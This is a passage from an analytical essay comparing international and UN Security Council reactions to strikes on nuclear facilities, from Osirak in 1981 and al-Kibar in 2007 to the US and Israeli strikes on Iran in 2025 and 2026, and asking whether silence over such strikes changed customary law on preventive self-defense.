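The strikes harmed inspections more directly than the Osirak raid had. Iraq stayed under safeguards after 1981, whereas Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors could then no longer verify the location of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### The Russian, Chinese and Pakistani draft

At the meeting on 22 June, Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a resolution calling for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. The draft named no country but condemned attacks on nuclear facilities, and the Indian news site ThePrint expected the United States to oppose it for that reason. The sponsors asked for comments by the evening of 23 June, according to *UN Security Council Meets on Iran* (2025), a Reuters report in The Algemeiner. They had not set a date for a vote.

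The Council apparently never voted on the draft. Security Council Report lists four Council meetings on Iran in June 2025 and records no votes. At the fourth, a routine briefing on 24 June, a UN official said that the Secretary-General had welcomed the announcement of a ceasefire earlier that day (UN Security Council, 2025). The ceasefire met the draft's main demand less than two days after the sponsors circulated it. They could still have pressed for the condemnation, but the United States could have vetoed it.

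No government therefore had to vote for or against a condemnation in 2025, and the United States did not have to use its veto. Many governments had criticized the strikes in speeches, but the Security Council never formally condemned them, whereas it had condemned the Osirak strike in 1981.

### The war of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. They struck about twenty cities and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at seven Arab countries, several of which had American bases. The Council met the same day.

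Security Council members Bahrain, China, Colombia, France and Russia called the emergency meeting, according to *Israel, U.S. stiff-arm U.N. during emergency Security Council meeting* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the American and Israeli airstrikes, saying they violated international law, including the UN Charter's ban on force. He then condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors. His criticism of the strikes was plainer than in June 2025, when he called the American bombing a dangerous escalation.

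Guterres also told the Council that the attack had followed a third round of indirect talks between the United States and Iran. The two sides had planned technical talks in Vienna for the following week, and he deeply regretted that "this opportunity of diplomacy has been squandered". In 1981 the United States had voted against Israel on the ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By that standard, the United States needed to explain why it had attacked between rounds of its own negotiations.

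The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that the United States was acting lawfully. He spent much of his speech on Iran's conduct over several decades, including an alleged plot to kill Trump. Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said the two countries had acted to stop an existential threat "before it became irreversible". That is an argument for a preventive strike, since a threat that can still be reversed may be years from an attack.

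Russia called the strikes unprovoked aggression. Pakistan condemned them as unwarranted and unlawful, but also condemned Iran's attacks on Arab states. Most Security Council members did not go that far. According to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026), none of the five European members (Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Latvia) condemned the United States and Israel outright.

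Britain denied taking part in the strikes and condemned Iran's retaliation. France called the escalation dangerous for everyone, but its ambassador sharply criticized Iran for obstructing IAEA inspectors. In a joint statement, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany strongly condemned Iran's strikes in the region and asked for talks to resume, but did not condemn the attack that had started the war. Britain and France had condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981.

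Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organization that works to prevent wars, told PassBlue that European governments had little room to criticize the United States while they needed its help against Russia. He said Britain and France were also frustrated with Iran's diplomacy and domestic repression, and had limited sympathy for its government.

The Arab League criticized Israel but did not address the legal question. Its UN observer, Maged Abdelaziz, suggested that Israel was being hypocritical because it claimed to be stopping an Iranian bomb while refusing to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. The Security Council had asked Israel to open them forty-five years earlier, in Resolution 487.

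The 2026 war is a weaker test than the 2025 war of how governments react to an attack on a nuclear site, because the attackers also killed a head of state and bombed cities across the country. Guterres reported at least 85 deaths at a girls' school in Minab. A government that condemned or excused all this may have had no settled view about bombing an enrichment plant. Still, it is striking that so many governments were reluctant to condemn the attack, since there was much more to condemn than in the Osirak raid.

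### Resolution 2817 and the failed drafts

On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026) lists Bahrain as the resolution's author, on behalf of the six Gulf monarchies and Jordan. The Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks on Gulf States* (2026) counts 135 co-sponsors, about seven in ten of the UN's members.

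The Council condemned "in the strongest terms" Iran's attacks on the seven countries, which had also hit Amazon data centers. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026), the Council found that the attacks breached international law and seriously threatened peace and security. It deplored the harm to civilians, demanded that Iran stop at once, and condemned any attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf.

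The resolution does not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Agence France-Presse (2026) reported that this omission had angered China and Russia and that Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, called the vote a "blatant misuse" of the Council. China and Russia could have vetoed the text but let it pass. A veto would have set them against all the Gulf monarchies, which had been attacked and had drafted the resolution.

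Iran's ambassador had a fair complaint that the Council was one-sided, but Resolution 2817 does not imply that the strikes on Iran were lawful. Even if the United States and Israel started an illegal war, Iran's right of self-defense would not automatically cover attacks on the cities and ports of other states. A government could vote for the resolution and still believe that both sides had broken the law, as Pakistan evidently did.

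Russia offered its own draft calling for an end to the war. China Daily (2026) reported that only China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia voted for it. Two members voted against, so the other nine must have abstained.

| Date in 2026 | Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Resolution 2817, on Iran's attacks on Arab states | 13 | 0 | 2 | Passed |
| March | Russian draft on ending the war | 4 | 2 | 9 | Failed for lack of votes |
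| 7 April | Draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11 | 2 | 2 | China and Russia vetoed it |

Russia's draft got four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. This is some evidence that the American veto was not the only obstacle to criticizing the war. But members who expect a veto have less reason to annoy the United States by voting "yes", and some may have abstained because the draft came from Russia, which was fighting its own illegal war in Ukraine.

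The roles were reversed in April, when Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had by then largely closed to trade. The draft encouraged states to coordinate defensive measures such as escorts for merchant ships (UN News, 2026). Russia told the UN Security Council that the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. The sponsors had already weakened the draft several times in the hope of avoiding a veto, according to AP's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*.

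### From the ceasefire to December 2026

On the day of that vote, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not reopen the strait. Less than two hours before his deadline, he suspended the attack for two weeks on condition that Iran accept a ceasefire and reopen the strait. The United States and Iran later signed a memorandum of understanding. But after drones hit two ships near the strait in late June, American forces struck Iran's coast and Iran fired at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain.

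The two governments agreed on 28 June to stop fighting, and Qatar arranged further talks in Doha. The United Nations summarized the Security Council meeting that followed in *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026). Bahrain told the Council it had suffered 808 missile and drone attacks since February. Iran's delegate accused the United States of launching "two wars of aggression" and betraying diplomacy both times. Most other speakers wanted to save the talks or reopen the strait, and mainly Iran and Russia still discussed the legality of the original attack.

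On 9 September the IAEA Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). This was the first such referral of Iran in twenty years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The Board closed its case against Syria the same month.

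The Council could not agree on what to do with the referral. Britain, France and Germany had restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, using a procedure in Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement. The procedure let them act without facing a veto. Russia and China maintain that the move was invalid and that Resolution 2231 expired the following month, so they opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions. When the Council met on the referral in October, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

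On 7 December the Council heard another briefing on Iran's nuclear program and debated a report on Resolution 2231, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). It had still not adopted a resolution condemning the strikes of 2025 or 2026.

### Imminent threat, continuing conflict or preventive war

Lawyers who defend the strikes of June 2025 as a response to an imminent threat rely on the broader meaning of "imminent", which allows a state to act at its last good opportunity. Iran had enough uranium for several bombs, its leaders regularly spoke of Israel's disappearance, and Israel had damaged its air defenses the previous October. If Israel had waited, Iran might have moved the uranium beyond the reach of any bomb.

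Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, answered this argument on the blog EJIL: Talk! on the day of the first strikes. He concluded from the public evidence that the attack was unlawful even under the broadest plausible version of anticipatory self-defense. That version still requires an attack to prevent, and he saw no convincing evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. Several independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council also rejected the claims of self-defense.

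Milanovic has the stronger argument. Iran in June 2025 was at roughly the same point as year six in the earlier example of Westria and Norland, with enough material for a bomb after further processing but no warheads and no known orders to use them. Israel could show that Iran had the capability, or something close to it, but not that Iran had decided to attack. Terry Gill's test, which requires concrete steps toward an attack and no other way to stop it, leads to a similar result. The United States and Iran had held five rounds of talks that spring and had scheduled a sixth for 15 June, two days after Israel struck.

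The argument that Israel and Iran were already at war avoids the question of whether an Iranian attack was imminent. If the war had begun in 2024, Israel would not need a new justification for each operation, and the legal questions would concern its choice of targets and the harm to civilians. The argument was more than a pretext, because Iran had fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024 and nearly 200 missiles that October.

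The weakness of this argument is that after Israel struck back on 26 October 2024, the two countries exchanged no direct attacks for more than seven months. Critics add that an armed conflict makes the laws of war apply but does not give either side a permanent right to resume fighting. Self-defense still has to be necessary, and bombing Natanz could not repel missiles that had landed the year before. Israel can point to Iran's support for armed groups during the gap, but international courts have generally required more than the supply of weapons and money before attributing a group's attacks to its sponsor.

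The American claim of collective self-defense in 2025 depended largely on Israel's claim of self-defense. Israel could ask an ally for help if it was defending itself lawfully. But if it had started an unlawful war, Iran was entitled to resist, and the United States could not claim self-defense against that resistance. It could still object to Iranian missiles that hit civilians.

The second war was harder to justify as a response to an imminent nuclear attack, because Trump had declared Iran's enrichment plants obliterated eight months earlier. Defenders of the war can reply that nobody outside Iran could account for the enriched uranium, and that Iran still had many missiles. Missing uranium is a strong reason to demand inspections, but it is not evidence of a coming attack. The ceasefire of June 2025 and the talks of February 2026 also made it harder to argue that the war was part of a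 continuing conflict.

Iran made the most use of the older cases. In 2025 its diplomats cited Resolution 487 as proof that the Security Council had already judged attacks on safeguarded sites to be unlawful. At a special session of the IAEA Board in 2026, they recalled the agency's response to the Osirak strike. They also reminded the Board that year that Iran had long condemned Israel's attacks on Syria. Lawyers who considered the strikes preventive cited Resolution 487 too, because Israel had used similar arguments in 1981 and the Council had still condemned its strike.

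The attackers had more to gain from citing the 2007 strike. But in their main public justifications they cited the danger Iran posed, and did not claim that governments' silence over al-Kibar had made preventive strikes lawful.

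## Why the reactions differed

An attacker can escape punishment in several ways. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel but imposed no penalty. It never met on the 2007 strike on al-Kibar. In June 2025 it met repeatedly on the strikes on Iran but adopted no resolution. These outcomes have different causes, so they are not degrees of the same leniency.

In 2007 an American veto or a shortage of votes could have stopped a Security Council resolution, but a veto could not have kept the Council from meeting. In 1981 the United States voted for the Council's resolution on the condition that it impose no penalty on Israel.

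Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, blurs these differences in *The Begin Doctrine*. INSS, a Tel Aviv research institute, published the paper in 2018 on the day Israel admitted the al-Kibar strike. Yadlin calls the response to Osirak "fairly moderate", because the penalties did not last, and the response to al-Kibar "supportive". He was judging the consequences for Israel, which were bearable both times. But the governments that voted for Resolution 487 took a position on the law, while most governments in 2007 took no position, which is far from support.

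### Seven attacks compared

Seven explanations for the contrast between 1981 and 2007 recur in the literature. The table below has a column for six of them. The seventh is that governments took a harder view of nuclear proliferation after 1991 and 2001, which readers can check against the dates. Whether a country was isolated is a matter of judgment, and the other entries are simplified.

| Attack | Did the attacker defend it openly? | Did the victim press for condemnation? | Was the site under safeguards? | Was the victim isolated? | Position of the United States | Visible harm | Formal response |
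|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | No | No | Yes | No | None known | Slight damage | None |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Voted to condemn | Reactor destroyed, several dead | Council, IAEA and General Assembly condemned it; no UN sanctions |
| Iraq on Bushehr, 1984–88 | No, denied it until 1987 | Yes | Not for most of the period | Yes | Wanted to slow Iran's program | Plant wrecked, at least one dead | None, despite complaints to the IAEA and UN |
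| United States on Tuwaitha, 1991 | Yes, as part of the war | No | Yes | Yes | Attacker | Two operating reactors destroyed | None |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | No | No, only letters about airspace | No, hidden | Yes | Silent, then sympathetic | Almost none | None; no Council meeting |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main targets | Partly | Attacker | Deaths, but no radiation off site | Council met, no resolution |
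| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Declared, but Iran had restricted inspections | Largely | Attacker | Heavy, in many cities | Council met, but condemned only Iran's attacks on Arab states |

Only Israel's strike on Osirak drew a formal condemnation. The strikes of June 2025 did not, although, as with Osirak, the attackers defended them, the victim protested and inspectors knew the sites. These three features together were therefore not enough to bring a condemnation.

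The most useful comparison is between Iran's and Israel's attacks on Osirak. The UN ignored Iran's raid and condemned Israel's, though both hit the same site, under the same safeguards and the same government, within nine months. The safeguards, Iraq's standing and attitudes to proliferation therefore cannot explain the difference. Unlike Iran, Israel destroyed the reactor, announced the raid and claimed a right to do it again, and Iraq complained loudly. Iran also had a much better claim to self-defense.

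### Israel made no claim to reject

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks governments kept quiet about al-Kibar because Israel had not claimed a legal right to strike first against distant threats. In *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), he argued that silence therefore did not harm the legal position of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. The movement had denounced the idea of such strikes as recently as 2005, and Heller finds it hard to believe that its members would have stayed silent if Israel had claimed a right to carry them out.

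The debates of 1981 support his view of how governments react to an open claim. Ireland and Yugoslavia both said that they had to respond to Israel's argument as well as to the bombing. In *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, Ruys (2018) reports that states from every region warned that Israel's reading of self-defense would let each government decide for itself which hypothetical dangers justified force. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, refused to extend Article 51 to cover a strike on a suspected weapons program.

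Yadlin writes that Israel had also decided not to take responsibility for the Osirak raid in 1981, but that Begin changed course, apparently because of the coming election. Silence would probably have helped Israel less then than it did in 2007, because Iraq wanted the world to know what had happened, the raid had killed a Frenchman, and the IAEA had a full record of the site.

The later cases show that an attacker can avoid condemnation without keeping quiet. The United States and Israel defended their strikes on Iran at length, and the Council still did not condemn them. The Non-Aligned Movement's response to al-Kibar also complicates Heller's argument. At its Tehran summit in 2012, it called the strike a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter", although Israel had still neither admitted nor defended the attack. The movement's members evidently did not need a legal claim to provoke them.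 But their statement supports Heller's other point, that their earlier silence had not meant approval.

Leonard Spector and Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear program, put more weight on the lack of information than on the lack of a legal claim. In *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* (2008), an article in Arms Control Today, they suggested that governments may have stayed silent partly because so little was disclosed. Israel would not name the target, Syria lied about it and the United States withheld its photographs. This fits the first seven months very well, but it does not explain why so few governments spoke up after the American briefing of April 2008, or after Israel's admission ten years later.

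Israeli officials have said in interviews that they kept silent to avoid giving Assad a reason to go to war. These interviews are good evidence of what Israel intended, but much weaker evidence of why Egypt or France kept quiet.

### Syria did not ask for a debate

The seven attacks drew a formal condemnation only when the victim demanded one. Iraq did not press for one in 1980 or 1991, and neither did Syria in 2007. A demand was not always enough, since Iran's failed in the 1980s and again in 2025 and 2026, but the record suggests that a condemnation is very unlikely without one.

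No rule requires a victim to ask before another government takes up its case, but doing so for Syria would have been difficult while Syria itself was reporting no casualties or damage. A spokesman for Syria's information ministry, quoted by Weitz, said that the Israelis "didn't even kill a goat".

Iraq's campaign in 1981 shows how much a determined country can do to draw an international response after it is attacked. More than twenty governments wrote to the president of the Security Council before the vote on Osirak. Iraq went on raising the raid in the General Assembly and at the disarmament talks in Geneva, and wrote some of the resolutions itself.

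Syria's letters to the UN show what it did not request, but not why. The best explanation is still Robin Wright's, that Syria feared publicity about its nuclear work.

### The reactor was secret

Another explanation, suggested by Chachko, is that governments may have kept silent because Syria was breaking the rules by secretly pursuing a nuclear weapons capability with help from North Korea. Yadlin also lists Syria's concealment from the IAEA among his reasons.

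The 1981 record solidly supports half of this explanation, because governments said openly that Iraq's compliance mattered to them. Ruys describes one delegate after another contrasting Iraq, which had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, with Israel, which had done neither. Delegates could not have defended Syria on the same grounds in 2007.

But safeguards have not reliably protected nuclear sites from attack. Tuwaitha was under safeguards when it was attacked in 1980 and 1991. The Arms Control Association's *After the Israeli and U.S. Strikes on Iran* pointed out that key Iranian sites were also under safeguards when the 2025 war began.

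Syria's failure to declare the reactor could explain a government's silence in September 2007 only if that government knew about it. According to Yadlin, Israel informed its key allies before the strike and other countries important to it afterwards. Those governments may have kept quiet because they knew what the building was, while others may have done so because they did not know what Israel had hit. By the end of April 2008 the American photographs were public, and anyone who defended Syria would also have had to justify an undeclared reactor.

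The secrecy probably mattered most through its effect on Syria, since the breach that weakened its case also kept it from making one.

### Syria had few friends

Syria had quarreled with most of its neighbors by 2007. Weitz points out that its interference in Lebanon and ties to Iran had alienated the region's Sunni Arab governments. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike*, written soon after the raid, noted that moderate Arab states that would once have been quick to condemn Israel were unusually quiet.

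Isolation could also explain why Iran's complaints in the 1980s achieved nothing and why there was no protest over Tuwaitha in 1991. It explains the reaction in June 2025 much less well. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had little liking for the Iranian government, but all three condemned Israel's attack, as The Jewish Independent's *Strike first, argue later* reported. They had just seen a war begin that might spread to the Gulf. The raid on al-Kibar was over in a night and Syria was playing it down, so Arab governments in 2007 could ignore an attack on a country they disliked at very little risk to themselves.

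Chachko also suggests that they were reticent because Assad's treatment of civilians had made his sovereign rights unattractive to defend. She adds that the Islamic State later held the area around al-Kibar and might have captured the reactor. Both points may help explain the quiet after Israel's admission in 2018, but they cannot explain the quiet in 2007, because Syria's civil war began in 2011.

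North Korea's part in the al-Kibar project gave other governments a separate reason for caution. Yadlin thinks North Korea's role as supplier won Israel support. The evidence fits better with governments avoiding the subject, because a public argument about al-Kibar would have endangered the six-party talks.

### What Washington wanted

The American position is the best-documented explanation, and it fits every row of the table. The Council condemned only one attack, which was also the only one that the United States voted to condemn. Part of this match is automatic, since the Council cannot pass a resolution over an American veto. But the declassified papers also show that the Reagan administration decided to condemn Israel but not punish it, and that British officials shaped their own policy to keep the American vote.

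Even in 1981, the United States meant less by condemning the Osirak raid than the resolution's text implied. In June it voted for the resolution, which called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards regime. In September Kenneth Davis, who led the American delegation at the IAEA's General Conference, said that the United States could not support the view that the raid was an attack on that regime or had damaged it (Simpson 2008, *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*).

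In 2007 the Bush administration would have preferred no strike. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Defense Secretary Robert Gates tried to persuade Israel "to confront, not attack", according to an account quoted by the Jewish Policy Center. But after the strike the administration kept Israel's secret, and it later expressed understanding for the decision. It would very probably have vetoed a Security Council condemnation, but no government proposed one or asked for a meeting. American sympathy may have discouraged complaints, but it cannot be the whole reason for their absence.

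The IAEA offers a partial check, because no government has a veto there. In 1981 its General Conference suspended technical aid to Israel against American wishes. The Conference met within weeks of the al-Kibar strike in September 2007, and Simpson reports that no one there mentioned the raid. She attributes some of the agency's caution to its memory of 1982. After the Conference rejected Israel's credentials that year, Britain and several other Western delegations walked out with the Americans, and the United States withheld its funding from the agency for five months. Hans Blix said a longer suspension "could cripple our operations".

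This argument is reasonable, and the reported American threat over funding in 2025 shows that the danger was real. But the 2007 Conference met before the press had identified the target, so delegates had little to discuss. In April 2008, ElBaradei criticized both the United States and Israel by name, which he would have been less likely to do if the memory of 1982 had intimidated the agency.

The American role was plainer in 2025 and 2026, because the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any criticism of itself. This is the main reason the Security Council did not condemn the strikes, even though they were carried out openly against declared sites. Iran probably also lacked the votes, judging by the failure of Russia's draft in March 2026.

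### A harder view of proliferation

*Syria's Reactor* (Clawson and Schenker 2008) suggests that by 2007 the world had become less optimistic that the IAEA could stop the spread of nuclear weapons. After the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment program, a clean report from the agency reassured people less than it had in 1981.

Spector offered a different version at the Arms Control Association's discussion in July 2008. He speculated that observers were "recalibrating" their reactions in light of the Bush doctrine, the policy of striking emerging threats early that the United States adopted after the attacks of 2001. He could have meant that they had come to accept such strikes, or only that the strikes no longer surprised them. Daryl Kimball, the moderator, went further. Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike* reported his view that world opinion tacitly approved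 of the strike "to a degree".

The timing counts against all three explanations. Governments had already ignored Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak and Iraq's attacks on Bushehr. They also ignored the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991, months before inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons program, the discovery that supposedly changed their minds. The Bush doctrine may even have made many governments more opposed to attacks on nuclear facilities. It led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned up no nuclear weapons program, and the Non-Aligned Movement restated its opposition to such attacks two years later.

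Europe is better evidence of a change. Britain and France condemned Israel in 1981 but did not condemn the strikes of 2025 and 2026. The reasons surely include distrust of Iran's nuclear program and Europe's need for American help against Russia, which are hard to separate. There is very little evidence from 2007 itself. The nearest thing to a document is an American official's statement in April 2008 that the world's most dangerous regimes could not be allowed to get the most dangerous weapons, and that was already official American policy.

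### Little visible harm

Some scholars say Iran's 1980 raid met with indifference because it did little damage. Limited harm could also explain the muted reaction to the al-Kibar strike, in which no deaths were confirmed and no radiation escaped. Yadlin's claim that Israel destroyed both reactors "without casualties" is wrong about Osirak, where Ruys counts four dead, including the French technician, and other accounts give a higher figure.

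Still, the toll at Osirak was small by the standards of war, and no radiation escaped there either. The Security Council condemned Israel anyway, so modest harm was not enough to protect an attacker. The 2026 war did far more damage than any other attack in the table, and the Council did not condemn it. Low casualties probably helped Israel a little in 2007 by making it easier for Assad to pretend that nothing had happened.

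### One condemnation, many possible causes

Only one of the seven attacks, the 1981 strike on Osirak, drew a condemnation, so almost any feature unique to that strike will appear to explain it. The conditions also tend to occur together. No one has openly bombed a hidden reactor whose owner then demanded a Council meeting, or secretly bombed an inspected reactor in peacetime. Either case would help to separate the effect of the attacker's silence from the effect of the victim's breach in hiding the reactor.

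Several of the explanations for 2007 are connected, and together they most likely account for why the Council never met. Syria avoided a debate because it was hiding a reactor, Israel's silence let Syria avoid one without losing face, and the Arab governments that might have insisted on a debate did not want to help Assad. The prospect of an American veto would have mattered more if anyone had proposed a resolution.

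Any account is weakest on why some governments stayed quiet. In a comment on Heller's article in Opinio Juris, Chachko accepted that her reading of the silence was speculative but said that his was too. Heller agreed, but thought his was less speculative, given what the Non-Aligned Movement had said in 2005. Marko Milanovic had been more cautious than either in 2012, in a reply to Lederman (2012), in *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. He found it very hard to read the lack of reaction as either approval or condemnation, because the facts were unclear and both Israel and Syria were deliberately ambiguous.

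Historians can study the 1981 reactions through verbatim speeches, recorded votes and internal American and British papers. The evidence for 2007 is mostly press reports, memoirs and interviews with the people who ordered the strike, and hardly any of it comes from the governments whose silence needs explaining.

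## Whether silence changed the law

Nobody knows for certain why most governments kept quiet about al-Kibar, but lawyers still have to decide how much legal weight their silence has. Craig Martin, a law professor, wrote in the 2012 discussion opened by Lederman that advocates of preventive self-defense were citing the lack of condemnation as a sign that the idea was gaining acceptance and might be turning into customary law. This mattered at the time because there was already talk of bombing Iran.

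Their argument works only if some states attacked nuclear programs at an early stage, those states believed that the law allowed it, and other states accepted that belief. The method for testing such claims comes from the International Law Commission (2018), a body of lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to help develop and codify international law. Its conclusions on custom are not binding, but courts give its work considerable weight. The conclusions require separate proof of a general practice and of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires that practice.

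### How much practice there was

By the end of 2007 Israel had bombed one reactor openly and another in secret. The closest other case was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. But Magi (2022) points out in *The Challenge to Jus ad Bellum* that only the United States and Australia invoked preventive self-defense. The other coalition members argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and so revived the Security Council's earlier authorization to use force. Most governments called the invasion unlawful.

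Magi added that Israel and the United States had so far held back from bombing Iran and North Korea, so even the states with the most to gain from a new right had not used it consistently. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 have weakened that point, but the practice is still not general, because the same two governments carry out almost all such strikes.

### Israel's missing legal argument

A bombing shows what a state did, but not what it thought the law was. The leading authority on this problem is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbors, and the judges considered whether states' earlier interventions had created a new right to intervene.

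In paragraph 207 of the judgment, which Kevin Jon Heller quotes in Opinio Juris, the judges said they had no authority "to ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". They said customary law might begin to change if a state relied on a new right to justify its conduct and other states shared its view in principle. American officials had given reasons for intervening abroad, such as a country's ideology or the size of its armed forces, but the judges treated these as statements of policy, not claims about the law.

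Heller applied this passage to al-Kibar. Israel offered no justification in 2007, and in 2018 it admitted the strike without claiming self-defense, so other governments had no legal view to accept or reject. Paragraph 207 concerned intervention in general, but its reasoning also applies to air strikes because the judges were explaining how customary law changes.

Christine Gray, a leading scholar of the law on the use of force, went further, suggesting that Israel's silence may mean it did not regard the doctrine of early strikes as "a plausible legal justification". Chachko, who quotes her, replied that the 2018 interviews point to a different motive, the wish to avoid a war with Syria.

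Chachko is probably right that Israel kept quiet in 2007 for strategic reasons. Gray's inference is also doubtful because Israel had defended the same kind of strike at length in 1981, and may still have believed its argument while expecting nobody else to. But a state that keeps quiet for strategic reasons has still not asserted a legal right. Chachko's reply also does not explain why Israel made no legal claim in 2018, when it was publishing cockpit video and no longer needed to help Assad deny anything. Chachko herself says that Israel's legal position is unknown and that Israel would do well to disclose one, if it exists.

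Marko Milanovic argued in the 2012 discussion that customary law has to form in public, because some states must put forward a rule and others must respond to it. A practice that nobody publicly justifies therefore has no effect on the law, even if everybody knows about it. Martin's first impression was that secret practice usually counts against a new right. If many governments covertly meddled in foreign elections, for example, their secrecy would suggest they knew they were breaking the law.

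Magi makes the best case that Israel did express a legal belief. She thinks it reasonable to infer that Israel acted in 2007 on the legal belief it expressed in 1981, because it has never withdrawn the Begin doctrine. This is persuasive as a guess about what Israeli ministers thought, but it is probably not enough under the *Nicaragua* judgment, since Netanyahu's 2018 restatement of the doctrine was a statement of policy. Heller also raised the possibility that Israel knew the raid was unlawful and went ahead anyway. Even if Magi is right about Israel's belief, other governments had firmly rejected it in 1981.

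### When silence counts as acceptance

Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 10(3), a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were "in a position to react" and the circumstances "called for some reaction". According to the Commission, a state was in a position to react if it knew of the practice, or must have known because of the publicity, and had enough time and ability to respond. Circumstances may call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's own interests or rights.

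In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, for example, Britain challenged Norway's method of drawing the limits of its coastal waters, which kept foreign boats out of valuable fishing grounds. Foreign governments had not objected to the method for decades, and the International Court of Justice took this as a sign that they did not consider it unlawful.

Most governments could not react to the bombing of a reactor until the American briefing of April 2008. Whether they needed to react after that is less clear. The Commission gives particular weight to silence from a state that knows of an action with an "immediate negative impact on its interests". Syria and Turkey fit that description best, and both complained in 2007, though not about the bombing of a reactor.

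In a 2011 study, the Australian legal scholar Andrew Garwood-Gowers asked whether the al-Kibar raid was a test case for "pre-emptive" self-defense. According to Magi, he concluded that the lack of protest could not count as acceptance because Israel had given no legal justification. In a book that Heller quoted in 2012, Tom Ruys argued that the uncertain facts, Israel's failure to justify the raid and the lack of reaction largely ruled it out as a precedent. He also noted that some members of the US Congress had proposed a resolution supporting Israel's right of self-defense, but the House never voted on it.

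In 2018 Chachko and Heller argued over the same point, both using "pre-emptive" to include strikes against distant threats. Chachko wrote that it would be "unwise" to treat the silence as acceptance of a new right, but thought it might suggest that some governments would consider such a right in extreme cases, since al-Kibar was secret, military and close to Israel. Heller answered that treating the silence as acceptance was legally inappropriate as well as unwise, because no reaction is called for when the attacker offers no legal justification.

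In a comment on Heller's article in Opinio Juris, Chachko replied that Conclusion 10(3) contains no such condition. She argued that the strike itself, or Israel's later admission, might have called for a reaction. She quoted the Commission's commentary, which says a reaction may be called for when, for example, a practice "(directly or indirectly)" affects the silent state's interests. Heller responded that governments cannot be expected to speculate about an attacker's legal views and then denounce them. He wrote that, at a minimum, the attacker must specifically invoke a rule before another state can acquiesce in it.

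Chachko was quoting an earlier draft of the commentary. The version that the Commission adopted later in 2018 leaves out "directly or indirectly", which weakens her case because the raid affected most governments only indirectly, if at all. It also refers to the silent state's "interests or rights", which may help her case, since every state has a legal interest in the ban on force and could say that a breach affects its rights.

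Chachko's reading fits the wording better, because Conclusion 10(3) refers to a reaction to a practice and does not mention a legal claim. Heller's more basic objection is that without a legal claim, nobody can tell which rule the silent governments are supposed to have accepted. They might have accepted a right to destroy any enemy's weapons program, or only a right to destroy a secret reactor. They might also have accepted no new right, because Israel and Syria had formally been at war for decades and a government could have seen the raid as part of that war.

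The United States did make a legal claim when it fired missiles at a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998. It linked the plant to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical weapons and told the Security Council that it was acting under Article 51. According to Magi, the Arab League called the strike a blatant violation of Sudan's sovereignty, and Russia, China and Pakistan criticized it harshly, while Britain and Israel approved. This fits Heller's view that governments respond to legal claims, though Sudan, unlike Syria, also asked for a Council meeting.

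### The Non-Aligned Movement's condemnation

The silence was also shorter and less general than Chachko and Heller assumed. In a comment on their exchange, Garwood-Gowers pointed out that the Non-Aligned Movement had condemned the raid in August 2012, at its summit in Tehran. Its leaders had already done so in July 2009, at a summit in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Egypt's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Security Council that September, shortly before the Council's high-level meeting on nuclear weapons (Abdelaziz, 2009, *Identical letters dated 11 September 2009 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt*).

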